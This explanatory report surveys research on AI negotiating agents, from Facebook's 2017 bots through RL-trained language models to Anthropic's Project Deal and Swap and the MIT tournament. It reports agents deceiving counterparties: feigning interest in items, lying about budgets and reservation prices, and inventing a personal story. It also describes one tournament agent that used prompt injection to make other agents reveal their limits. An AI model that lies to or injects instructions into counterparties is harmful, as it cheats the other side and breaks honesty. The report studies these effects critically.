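Real models do not start out honest and competent, as the agents in the example do. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five untrained models in sales where one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own. In theory the informed side should take most of the surplus, but with all five models it got less than half, apparently because it conceded toward the uninformed side's extreme opening offers. Training on profit could correct some mistakes like this before it does any harm.

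The usual reply to the prisoner's dilemma is that people deal with each other more than once. A supplier that squeezes a customer this year may lose the contract next year. In the example, honesty pays for both sides if each deal has at least a 68 percent chance of being followed by another. That threshold is the gain from cheating once, $11.11 − $8.33, divided by $11.11 − $7.03. The calculation assumes that the victim notices immediately and bargains hard in every later deal.

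Sellers can't easily tell when a buyer's agent is bluffing, because a low bid may come from a buyer who really does place little value on the item. Still, one model may bargain for millions of people, and sellers who compared notes could learn that its "final offer" is never final. The model would then have a reputation, and one user could get a worse deal because of how it had bargained for another. This would give its developer a reason to have it bargain with restraint, even in a sale between strangers. But a reputation for toughness can also be profitable. If everyone knows that an agent never improves its first offer, the sensible response may be to accept that offer.

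A test that treats each negotiation separately can't reward this kind of restraint. The agents studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues remember nothing from one sale to the next, so an agent that behaves well in one sale gets no credit for it in later ones.

### Facebook's agents in 2017

Facebook's chatbots for haggling over books, hats and balls were an early case of agents trained to bargain for their own benefit. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had people divide a few of these items by typing messages to each other. Each item was worth a different number of points to each person, the whole collection was worth 10 points to each, and neither could see the other's values. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

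The imitator wrote fluent English but was too willing to compromise. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high numerical reward. Here the reward was the agent's own points. They also let the agent plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each message it might send.

The resulting agent bargained hard. Nobody had programmed it to deceive, but it had learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving them up. In one conversation, the agent valued only the hats but asked for the books as well. When the person objected, it gave up the books and finished with all 10 of its possible points. The person got 6 points, and no other division would have given either of them more without giving the other less, so the deception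 affected who got what without wasting anything.

The waste came from conversations that ended without a deal. The agent reached agreement 94.4 percent of the time when practicing against a copy of the imitator. With people, who thought they were talking to another person, it reached agreement 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for the imitator. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent that kept repeating the same demand, and the agent had not learned this from practicing with a simulated partner.

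The agent's tougher bargaining gained it nothing overall. It averaged 8.0 points in the deals it made with people, up from the imitator's 6.2. With failed deals included, it averaged 4.6, slightly below the imitator's 4.7, and the people's average fell by more than a quarter, from 5.8 points to 4.2. The training was a success only if failed deals are left out of the score.

### What MERIT feedback rewards

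Nine years later, researchers at Amazon, LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST argued in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) that profit alone is a poor measure of good bargaining. They built AgoraBench, a benchmark in which a model buys goods such as cameras and drones in nine kinds of market. In some markets the seller may lie about quality, while others involve a monopoly, payment by installments or a seller with a bad reputation.

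They score the buyer with a formula called MERIT, a weighted sum of three numbers:

- consumer surplus, which is the buyer's surplus share, (v − p)/(v − c)
- negotiation power, which is how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first ask toward the seller's cost
- acquisition ratio, which measures how closely the item the buyer got resembles the one it wanted

The weights are about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. The researchers showed 180 people pairs of negotiations, asked which in each pair was better, and chose the weights that best predicted the answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting people's choices, and profit alone scored 0.68.

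The improvement is real, but a score can match people's judgments of a buyer's performance without being fair to the seller. Two of the three terms rise whenever the price falls, and none measures the seller's gain. Suppose the keyboard seller first asks $90 and the buyer gets exactly the keyboard it wanted. At $55, an even split, the buyer scores 2.23. At $45, the buyer scores 2.74, but the seller's gain drops from $15 to $5. The score also depends on the seller's opening price. If the seller had first asked $120, the same $55 deal would score higher, though neither side would be better off.

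The acquisition term encourages a buyer to complete a purchase, because it carries more than a third of the weight and a buyer who walks away acquires nothing. Oh and colleagues used MERIT as feedback, both in a model's prompt and in fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Both methods raised deal rates for several models, and the weight on acquisition may help explain why. So a score built around the buyer's interests can produce more agreement if it gives enough credit for getting the item.

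The models still rank differently on MERIT than on deal rate. Without this feedback, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average MERIT score of the five models tested and closed 80.3 percent of its deals, while GPT-3.5 Turbo closed 88.5 percent but had a lower MERIT score.

### Reinforcement learning with language models

Since early 2026, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train large language models to negotiate. Most reward an agent for its own share of the surplus or something similar, but they treat failed and harmful deals differently, which greatly affects the result.

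Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized open model from the Qwen family to buy products listed on Amazon. Its reward was its surplus share, with zero for no deal and a penalty for offering more than its budget. At first the model opened close to the most it could pay. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers a little, and more deals closed. Later it lowered them again, but kept sellers talking, and about 90 percent of worthwhile deals went through.

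By the end of training, the model's average share of the surplus in completed deals had risen from 24 to 84 percent, and its deal rate from 73 to 92 percent. The untrained model negotiated so poorly that training it to increase its own gain also reduced breakdowns.

The results were different when the trained buyer faced a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, which it had not encountered in training. It earned a reward of 0.408, more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. But it failed to close 25 percent of worthwhile deals, compared with fewer than 9 percent for GPT-5.4. A customer choosing by reward would pick the trained buyer, even though nearly three times as many worthwhile deals would fail.

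Liu and colleagues describe what the model learned as persuasion. In their example, the model has a budget of $56 but tells the seller that it can go no higher than $30, and the lie works. The published scores cover price, agreement and budget but not honesty, so a model that lies successfully can get the same scores as one that argues well.

#### Rewarding any deal at all

Bergemann and colleagues got almost the opposite result because of how they wrote the reward. They first trained Qwen models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The trained models held out for better terms and roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most settings, but many of them closed fewer deals. When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent.

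Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The deal rate recovered to 99.0 percent, and the seller's surplus share fell back to 40.2 percent, barely above the 39.4 percent it had before any training. The reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss, so the model had no incentive to refuse a losing deal. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model, as a seller against OpenAI's o3-mini, still made a deal 6.5 percent of the time, up from 4.0 percent before training. The high deal rate here partly reflects that the model became worse at refusing bad deals. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for such deals. Liu and colleagues penalized their buyer for exceeding its budget, and it almost stopped doing so.

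#### Honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model using its share of the surplus as the reward, with zero for no deal. They had GPT-5.2 rate how honest each agent was about its reservation price, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side against the agent's own interest.

The seller was trained in sales where it knew the buyer's reservation price. Depending on the training method, the average agreed price rose by 35 or 47 percent of the available surplus, the seller's honesty rating fell by 0.44 or 0.72, and the deal rate dropped by 13 or 28 percentage points. With the harsher method, the average price ended up slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. Buyers trained the same way got much lower prices and also became less honest.

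When the researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices mostly shifted toward the seller and fewer deals closed, though this training might have been expected to produce even splits. When one side knew more than the other, their combined surplus fell by as much as 14 percent of the amount available. The prisoner's dilemma predicts a fall in combined surplus, and it happened even though a price acceptable to both sides always existed.

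Part of the measured drop in honesty may really be harder bargaining, since asking for an outrageous price is not lying. In one sale of salt, the untrained and trained sellers sent nearly identical pleasantries about finding a fair price. The untrained seller asked for $5.50 and was rated 2 for honesty. The trained seller asked for $7.00, more than the buyer's limit, and was rated 0. A model can also lie without this training. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers tested without it, claimed as a seller that it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its reservation price was $1.32.

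Other training produces similar language. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes agents trained in six negotiation settings. In one based on Craigslist sales, reinforcement learning raised the share of messages mentioning a "final offer" or "firm limit" to 13.3 percent.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) counts real and invented limits together, but either kind makes a breakdown more likely if the other side also has a firm limit.

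#### Taking from the buyer or creating value

Most of these experiments concern a single price, where one side's gain in a completed deal is always the other's loss. A contract with several terms can let both sides gain. For example, a seller who can deliver early at little cost might agree to do so for a buyer who badly needs it, in return for a higher price.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the seller's own result, less a small deduction for dragging out the negotiation. Failing to reach a deal scored lower than the worst possible contract. They then tested the sellers against two buyers they had not used in training.

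With the standard training setting, the largest model's gain came almost entirely from the buyer, whose loss equaled 93 percent of it, and the two sides' combined result didn't measurably change. When Tabacof and Joglekar tripled the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the seller gained about as much, but the buyer's loss was only 48 percent of that gain and the rest was new value. The reward was the same in both cases, so knowing what a developer rewards isn't enough to predict whether training will create value or only shift it from one side to the other. A test therefore has to measure both sides' results. However, they trained each version only once, and another run might have divided the gains differently.

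### Companies that train on bargaining scores

At least two companies have trained experimental models on bargaining scores. Facebook did so in 2017, and Tabacof and Joglekar did so at Fin AI Research, part of the customer-service software company Intercom. Tabacof and Joglekar expect language models to start buying and selling for companies and customers soon, which gives their employer a commercial interest in the result. Neither paper reports using its trained negotiator in a product. The experiments don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta now trains the models it sells this way.

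A retailer that wants a tough negotiator could train its own AI seller to maximize profit, whatever standards the large AI developers adopt for their models. Tabacof and Joglekar's second-largest seller model runs on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor. It scored 0.601 on their test, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6 Terra, although it had already matched both before they trained it.

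## Anthropic's trading experiments with real goods

In Project Deal and Project Swap, which Anthropic ran to study AI's economic effects, Claude agents had to find out what people wanted before they could bargain for it. In most simulated negotiations, the researchers tell each agent exactly what a deal is worth to its principal, so a seller's agent with a reservation price of $40 can't be mistaken about that figure, even if it lies about it. People rarely give such clear instructions. They may not have decided the lowest price they would accept for an old bike, and they may forget to mention that they already own a snowboard.

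### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. One participant wanted to seem nice because the other traders were coworkers. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent.

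The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software cycled through them at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language, with no set procedure for making or accepting offers. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents didn't ask their principals to approve a price. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way.

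The researchers ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, which used only Opus, determined what people actually exchanged. Participants didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey about their results in all four.

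In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The negotiations were mostly friendly. In one all-Opus exchange, a buyer's agent said it wanted any kind of bike and could spend up to $100. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the repairs the bike needed and offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. A hard bargainer would not have revealed the $100 budget, and a ruthless seller might have used it to hold out for more.

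Some mistakes had nothing to do with price. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. There is no sign that the story won anyone a better deal, and the day with the dog went ahead.

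### What the stronger model gained

The researchers compared prices for the same item, because an agent could get a higher average price simply by having a principal who owned something expensive. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Haiku and once through Opus. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku.

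The main price estimates use more of the data, drawing on the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. The researchers fitted a regression, which finds the estimates that best fit all the prices together. It estimated how much the price changed when Opus represented the seller and how much it changed when Opus represented the buyer, allowing for each item's typical price and for differences between the markets. The researchers also compared the number of deals each person made with Opus to the number the same person made with Haiku.

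| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and of the four effects, only those on price and number of deals meet that threshold. The stronger model moved the price by about an eighth of the average, which was $20.05. Half of all items cost $12 or less. Someone who made the typical five or six deals would have been around $14 better off with Opus from prices alone.

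The price estimates have a weakness as a measure of bargaining, because they cover only items that sold. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the $2.68 reflects better searching as well as better haggling. The ruby shows how much a price can depend on things other than haggling. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35, while Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Two thirds of the $30 difference was already there in the opening prices.

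Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression estimate of $2.45 for the effect of the buyer's model. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what the agents were selling, so $2.45 is the better estimate of what a weak agent costs a buyer.

Better prices only gave Opus users a larger share of the surplus. Their extra deals could have increased the total surplus, but some may have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made. The market that counted, in which every agent was Opus, had 186 deals. The other three averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. Unless the second all-Opus market was much busier than the first, the weaker agents didn't reduce the total amount of trade. Opus users may have mostly gained a larger share of roughly the same amount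 of trade.

The setting was also less competitive than most markets, because the traders were spending their employer's money and would see each other at work the next day. Anthropic warns that in a more competitive market, companies might design their listings to win the attention of AI agents, just as online shops now compete for human attention. A stronger model might have a larger advantage in that kind of market, or a smaller one if sellers post fixed prices. The finding that stronger models get better deals is more secure than the dollar amounts, because Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues had already found that weaker agents got worse deals in simulated retail sales.

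### Aggressive instructions

Telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once the researchers allowed for those higher asking prices, the advantage fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

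This is weaker evidence than the comparison between models. The researchers assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and people who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the others in what they owned or how attached they were to it. Claude read the participants' interviews to decide which of them counted as aggressive. With so few traders, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 paper by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

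Perhaps the agents weren't very aggressive. Anthropic doubts that Claude was bad at following instructions, and mentions an agent that was told to talk like a sad cowboy and did so throughout. But for a model whose training has made it agreeable, keeping up an accent is easier than turning down a reasonable offer from a friendly counterparty. The cowboy agent accepted $65 for the bike as soon as the seller's agent proposed it.

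### Project Swap

Project Swap removed money from the trade and gave the researchers more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. After a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, each sent an agent to a trading floor to promote the book and exchange it with other people's agents. Anthropic's stated goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy. That goal concerns the whole market, whereas Project Deal's main findings concern what each agent won for the person it represented.

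The researchers also measured directly how well the agents understood their principals. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent guessed that ranking. For each pair of books, the researchers checked whether the agent had correctly picked the one its principal preferred. The agents were right for 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 it would get by guessing at random.

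Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agents were still wrong about almost two pairs in five. An agent that wrongly believes its principal prefers thrillers to history will give up the history book, and neither side will have reason to suspect a mistake. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented.

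A company trying to improve such an agent might therefore gain more from interviewing users for longer than from improving how the agent haggles. Tests that give the model a reservation price can't show this, because the model doesn't have to find out what the user wants or how much they would pay, so a model could come first in every simulated negotiation and still get a real user the wrong book.

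Because the researchers had recorded the participants' tastes, they could also score the reruns, in which they changed the agents' models and instructions. Anthropic again found that the model made more difference than the instructions. According to Colliander, whose Swedish article summarizes the company's report, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by roughly 0.12, about six times as much.

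If the scale runs evenly from the worst of ten books to the best, each place in the ranking is worth 0.11. Being ruthless would then have moved an agent's principal up about a fifth of a place, and using a better model would have moved them up about one full place.

Books may also be a poor test of ruthlessness. A seller can raise a cash price by a dollar, but agents swapping books must trade them whole. A ruthless agent can still hold out for a better book, exaggerate the merits of its own or refuse to trade, but holding out is risky when other agents can go elsewhere. The small advantage of ruthlessness in book trades therefore doesn't show that it would gain an agent as little in a cash sale or in a contract with a sole supplier.

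### What ruthless agents cost the others

In this market, a single user lost about 0.02 by having a considerate agent, a sixth of what the user would have gained from the better model. A developer could therefore make agents take other people's interests into account here with little loss to customers, and could more than make up for that loss by improving the model.

A gap of 0.02 between ruthless and considerate agents in the same markets doesn't show how much the ruthless agents harm everyone else. Suppose that agents would average 0.60 if all of them were considerate. When half become ruthless, the ruthless agents might rise to 0.61 while the considerate ones fall to 0.59, so that one group gains exactly what the other loses. Or the ruthless agents might stay at 0.60 while the considerate ones fall to 0.58, so that half the participants lose and nobody gains. Both groups could even end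 up worse off, at 0.57 and 0.55, and each user would still do better with a ruthless agent than with a considerate one.

The last of these outcomes is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. Detecting it requires comparing a market where every agent is considerate with one where every agent is ruthless, and perhaps with some in between, because comparing ruthless and considerate agents within one market can't reveal it. Rerunning the trading floors, as Anthropic did, makes such comparisons easier because participants don't have to bring in more books.

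Ruthlessness could reduce the market's total value even without lies or threats. Suppose a participant likes two books equally and holds one of them. Swapping it for the other would leave this participant no worse off and might give a colleague their favorite. An agent instructed to see that everyone gets a book they like has a reason to agree, but a ruthless agent doesn't. If it refuses, the colleague doesn't get their favorite and nobody gains. The refusal lowers the value of the market as a whole, although it isn't a breakdown in the strict sense, because the deal would have benefited only one side.

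### What the measures leave out

Prices, deal counts and satisfaction ratings measure what an agent did for its user, and the book rankings measure how well the agent knew what its user wanted. Fairness ratings come closest to measuring how agents treat the other side, but they depend on what people know. If a seller's agent invents a rival buyer and the other side believes it, the buyer pays more and may still rate the deal as fair. To find the lie, someone would have to read the negotiation and check the agent's statements against the facts.

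Averages can also hide unfairness. Project Deal's scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. A market in which half the deals were very unfair to the seller and half were very unfair to the buyer would average 4, as would a market in which every deal was fair. The averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku are therefore weak evidence that people found each deal fair.

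Neither experiment put the agents under the kind of pressure that worries conflict researchers. The worst an agent could do to a counterparty was refuse to trade, and the other side then usually missed out on a $12 item or a book. No agent could threaten to cause harm, so the experiments couldn't test how Claude makes threats or responds to them. The agents also had no long business relationship to protect, since an agent that bargained hard with a colleague wouldn't face that colleague in contract talks the next year. The employees did have to get on with their coworkers, which may have made their instructions kinder.

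Anthropic's Frontier Red Team addressed some of these gaps in its paper on groups of agents. The team writes that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a result. They struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge. A counterparty in a negotiation is this kind of peer. The team also warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to harm when many agents interact. A market of 69 agents trading for a week is a small test for such harm.

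### Losses that people don't notice

In the Project Deal survey, 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other ranked their two sets of results. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus, and eleven preferred those with Haiku. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. Anthropic concluded from this split and the nearly equal ratings for fairness and satisfaction that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage.

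The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 60 percent of all users would prefer what Opus got them, a sample of this size would detect that preference only about one time in seven. The experiment shows that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but a fair number of people may still have sensed it.

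Participants ranked two collections of purchases rather than judging which agent got better prices, so someone who preferred the Haiku results may simply have liked the items more. A loss of around $14 also might not matter much to an employee who was given $100 to spend. Still, participants saw what their agents had achieved in all four markets, which customers normally can't do. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate a salary will see one offer and can't tell from it whether another agent would have got 10 percent more.

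Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that customers can't judge its quality even after they have paid. Car repair is the usual example, since most drivers can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. A bad negotiator is equally hard to recognize, because the user sees the agreed price but not the price at which the other side would have walked away.

Even with experience, users may not notice that an agent is getting them worse deals. Roggio, writing for online merchants about Project Deal, suggests that a business might not immediately notice its purchasing agent paying suppliers slightly too much, and that these small losses could add up over thousands of transactions. A large company can check by trying two agents on similar contracts, which a person selling one bike can't do.

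People who work with agents may also be slow to question them. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favor one option. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. The experiment involved no negotiation, and following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since decisions like these often have more than one reasonable answer. But if experts defer this often in their own field, an ordinary user seems unlikely to challenge an agent that calls a price fair.

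This weakens the link between demand and better bargaining. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between good decisions and saved effort, but customers can make it only if they can recognize a good decision. If they can't, a developer that spends money on better bargaining may not win any customers. In Project Deal, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such an agent, but they had apparently missed the main differences in the service's quality.

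Demand for fairer agents is even harder to create, because the people with the most reason to object to a ruthless agent are on the other side of its deals. They didn't choose the agent, and in Project Deal they didn't rate deals made by the stronger model as less fair. The agent's own user might prefer that it treat people decently, but would have to read its conversations to learn whether it does. A developer could therefore sell an agent that exploits the other side and hear no complaints from either party.

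The same ignorance also reduces the pressure on developers to build agents that bargain harder. Customers who can't tell that a tough agent got them an extra $2 have little reason to switch to it, and its developer gains little by risking a scandal. A published score that customers trusted would restore the pressure, because they could choose between agents without judging their own deals. But a ranking by price alone would have put Opus ahead in Project Deal without showing whether its gains came at other people's expense.

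Unequal access to good agents makes the question more pressing. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who studies negotiation between AI agents, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. But as Colliander reports, she also warned that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go mainly to the wealthiest people. People who don't know that a richer counterparty has a better agent probably won't ask for help or insist on a fixed price, though they could do either if they knew.

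## Negotiation tournaments and simulated markets: which tactics win

Anthropic's trading experiments compared only a few kinds of instruction. Simulations can compare hundreds of agents on identical tasks, and a thousand negotiations with a small model can cost less than a dollar. In the largest such test, the MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations, friendly agents did well because they closed more deals. In some other simulations, agents that made extreme demands or held out longer took the larger share.

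### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT tournament, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for bargaining agents. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the entrant's advice, so that differences in results would come from the instructions.

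In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. The entrants then saw their results and could revise their agents. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair and the terms of two contracts, one for employment and one for a rental. Every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role.

The researchers judged each agent on its own gain, the two sides' joint gain, the impression it left on the counterparty, and speed. In the furniture sales, an agent's gain was how far the price beat what a used furniture store would have offered, and an agent earned nothing if the two sides failed to agree. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it earned 500 if they failed to agree.

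To measure style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each entrant's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pushing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with the model.

A warm agent can still be dishonest. One entry, "Mr. Nice Guy", scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. Its instructions were to thank the other side sincerely in about every second message and, where appropriate, to say that it ran a (presumably invented) group of 21,000 people, mostly students, and could find buyers for more tables in return for a low price today.

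The agents reached a deal in 75 percent of the table negotiations, 68 percent of the chair negotiations, 69 percent of the employment negotiations and 63 percent of the rental negotiations. Warmer agents closed significantly more deals in all four. The table below shows how an agent's own result changed with 50 more points of warmth or dominance, based on the researchers' regressions. "No clear effect" means the change was not statistically significant.

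| Negotiation | Average result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | no clear effect | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

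Warm agents earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. In the deals they completed, they usually got slightly worse terms than colder agents, but that doesn't prove they gave money away. A cold agent's average for completed deals excludes its hardest negotiations when they fail. A warm agent may close the same negotiations on modest terms, which lowers its average even though it gains from them.

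Warmth also raised joint gains in the contracts, again by producing more deals. Completed employment contracts were worth around 4,290 points to the two sides together, and most were within a few percent of that figure, regardless of who negotiated them. A failed negotiation was worth 1,000. The impression score also depended mainly on reaching a deal, since counterparties gave similar ratings after nearly every completed one. These ratings came from AI agents, but the researchers found in a separate check that such ratings correlate moderately with people's own. Closing a deal therefore improved an agent's scores for its own gain, joint gain and the impression it left.

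The evidence that dominant agents caused breakdowns is weaker than most accounts suggest. Vaccaro and her co-authors write that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, and Walsh reports the same in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT Sloan. But in the researchers' main regressions, an agent's dominance had no significant effect on its deal rate in any of the four negotiations. The support is mostly indirect, in that dominant agents had longer conversations and longer conversations failed more often. When the researchers also accounted for the counterparty's style, a dominant counterparty made a deal less likely in the table sale but not in the final round.

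The tournament therefore gives stronger evidence that friendliness helps than that firmness hurts. Even the evidence for friendliness is limited, because entrants chose their agents' styles, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways.

The 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, in the second. They did so after receiving feedback on the table sale, in which warmth had helped and dominance had made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. This weakens the hope that published scores will make agents less prone to conflict, though a company that can run thousands of its own tests might respond to its scores more sensibly than a contestant with one set of results.

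#### Stealing information and preparing well

One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection. Its messages included instructions that made other agents reveal terms they were willing to accept, and it then pressed for those terms whenever they offered less. A score based only on the agent's own gain would have rewarded this exploitation. The agent did not do well overall because the tournament's ranking also counted the counterparties' ratings, on which it finished in the bottom 12 percent.

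The agent that earned the most points in the contracts relied on preparation. It was instructed to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making offers, and to keep this reasoning hidden. It also came close to the top for joint gain and received the second-highest ratings from counterparties. Negotiators have long heard the same advice but often skip the preparation, which an agent can do every time.

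### Strong models against weak ones

The tournament used one model with many sets of instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead gave similar instructions to nine models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, the experiment on simulated retail sales that Stanford HAI summarized. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products ranging from electronics to real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated using GPT-4o.

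The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no deal could benefit both sides, so overall deal rates don't measure efficiency.

The main score was the discount from the retail price, which buyers tried to raise and sellers tried to keep down. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator in both roles combined, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. But as a seller, o3 had a below-average deal rate at every budget level. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with enough sales. GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale but closed few deals, while GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many at thin margins. A company could truthfully advertise o3, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o-mini as the best seller, depending on whether it ranked them by discount, total profit or profit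 per sale.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model shifted the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 cases that ended in a deal under all seven pairings they tested. In the baseline, the strong model DeepSeek-R1 acted as both buyer and seller. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price by 1 to 2 percent. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 lowered it by 14.13 percent.

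The researchers, and later Stanford HAI, describe that 14 percent as lost profit. Their figures are average sale prices, which fell from $1,423,090 to $1,221,980. The percentage loss of profit could be much greater. If a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and normally sells it for $20,000, a price 14.13 percent lower would be $17,174, and the dealer's profit would fall from $4,000 to $1,174, or by 71 percent. Expensive properties also dominate the average, so it shows little about what a weak agent would cost someone selling a phone.

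Weak models also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining style. The smaller Qwen model agreed to exceed its budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, while the stronger models stayed below 3 percent. When selling to buyers with the lowest budget, that Qwen model sold below cost almost 18.5 percent of the time. Some agents kept asking for a lower price until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its final one.

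Other buyers paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller often asked early how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite instructions to keep its budget private unless necessary, and the seller then asked for a price close to that amount. Even when this didn't happen, buyers with more money bargained less. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the budget settings with the largest and smallest discounts. Someone who gives an agent access to a full bank account might pay more for that reason alone.

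Telling agents to bargain harder would help with the last problem but might make the endless haggling worse. Sellers that accept less than an item cost them need better arithmetic or a simple program that checks each deal before it goes through.

### Finding someone to trade with

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided who would negotiate with whom. In Microsoft's simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, a customer's agent first has to find a business worth negotiating with, as it would in a real market. It searches a catalog without knowing which businesses can fill the order or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

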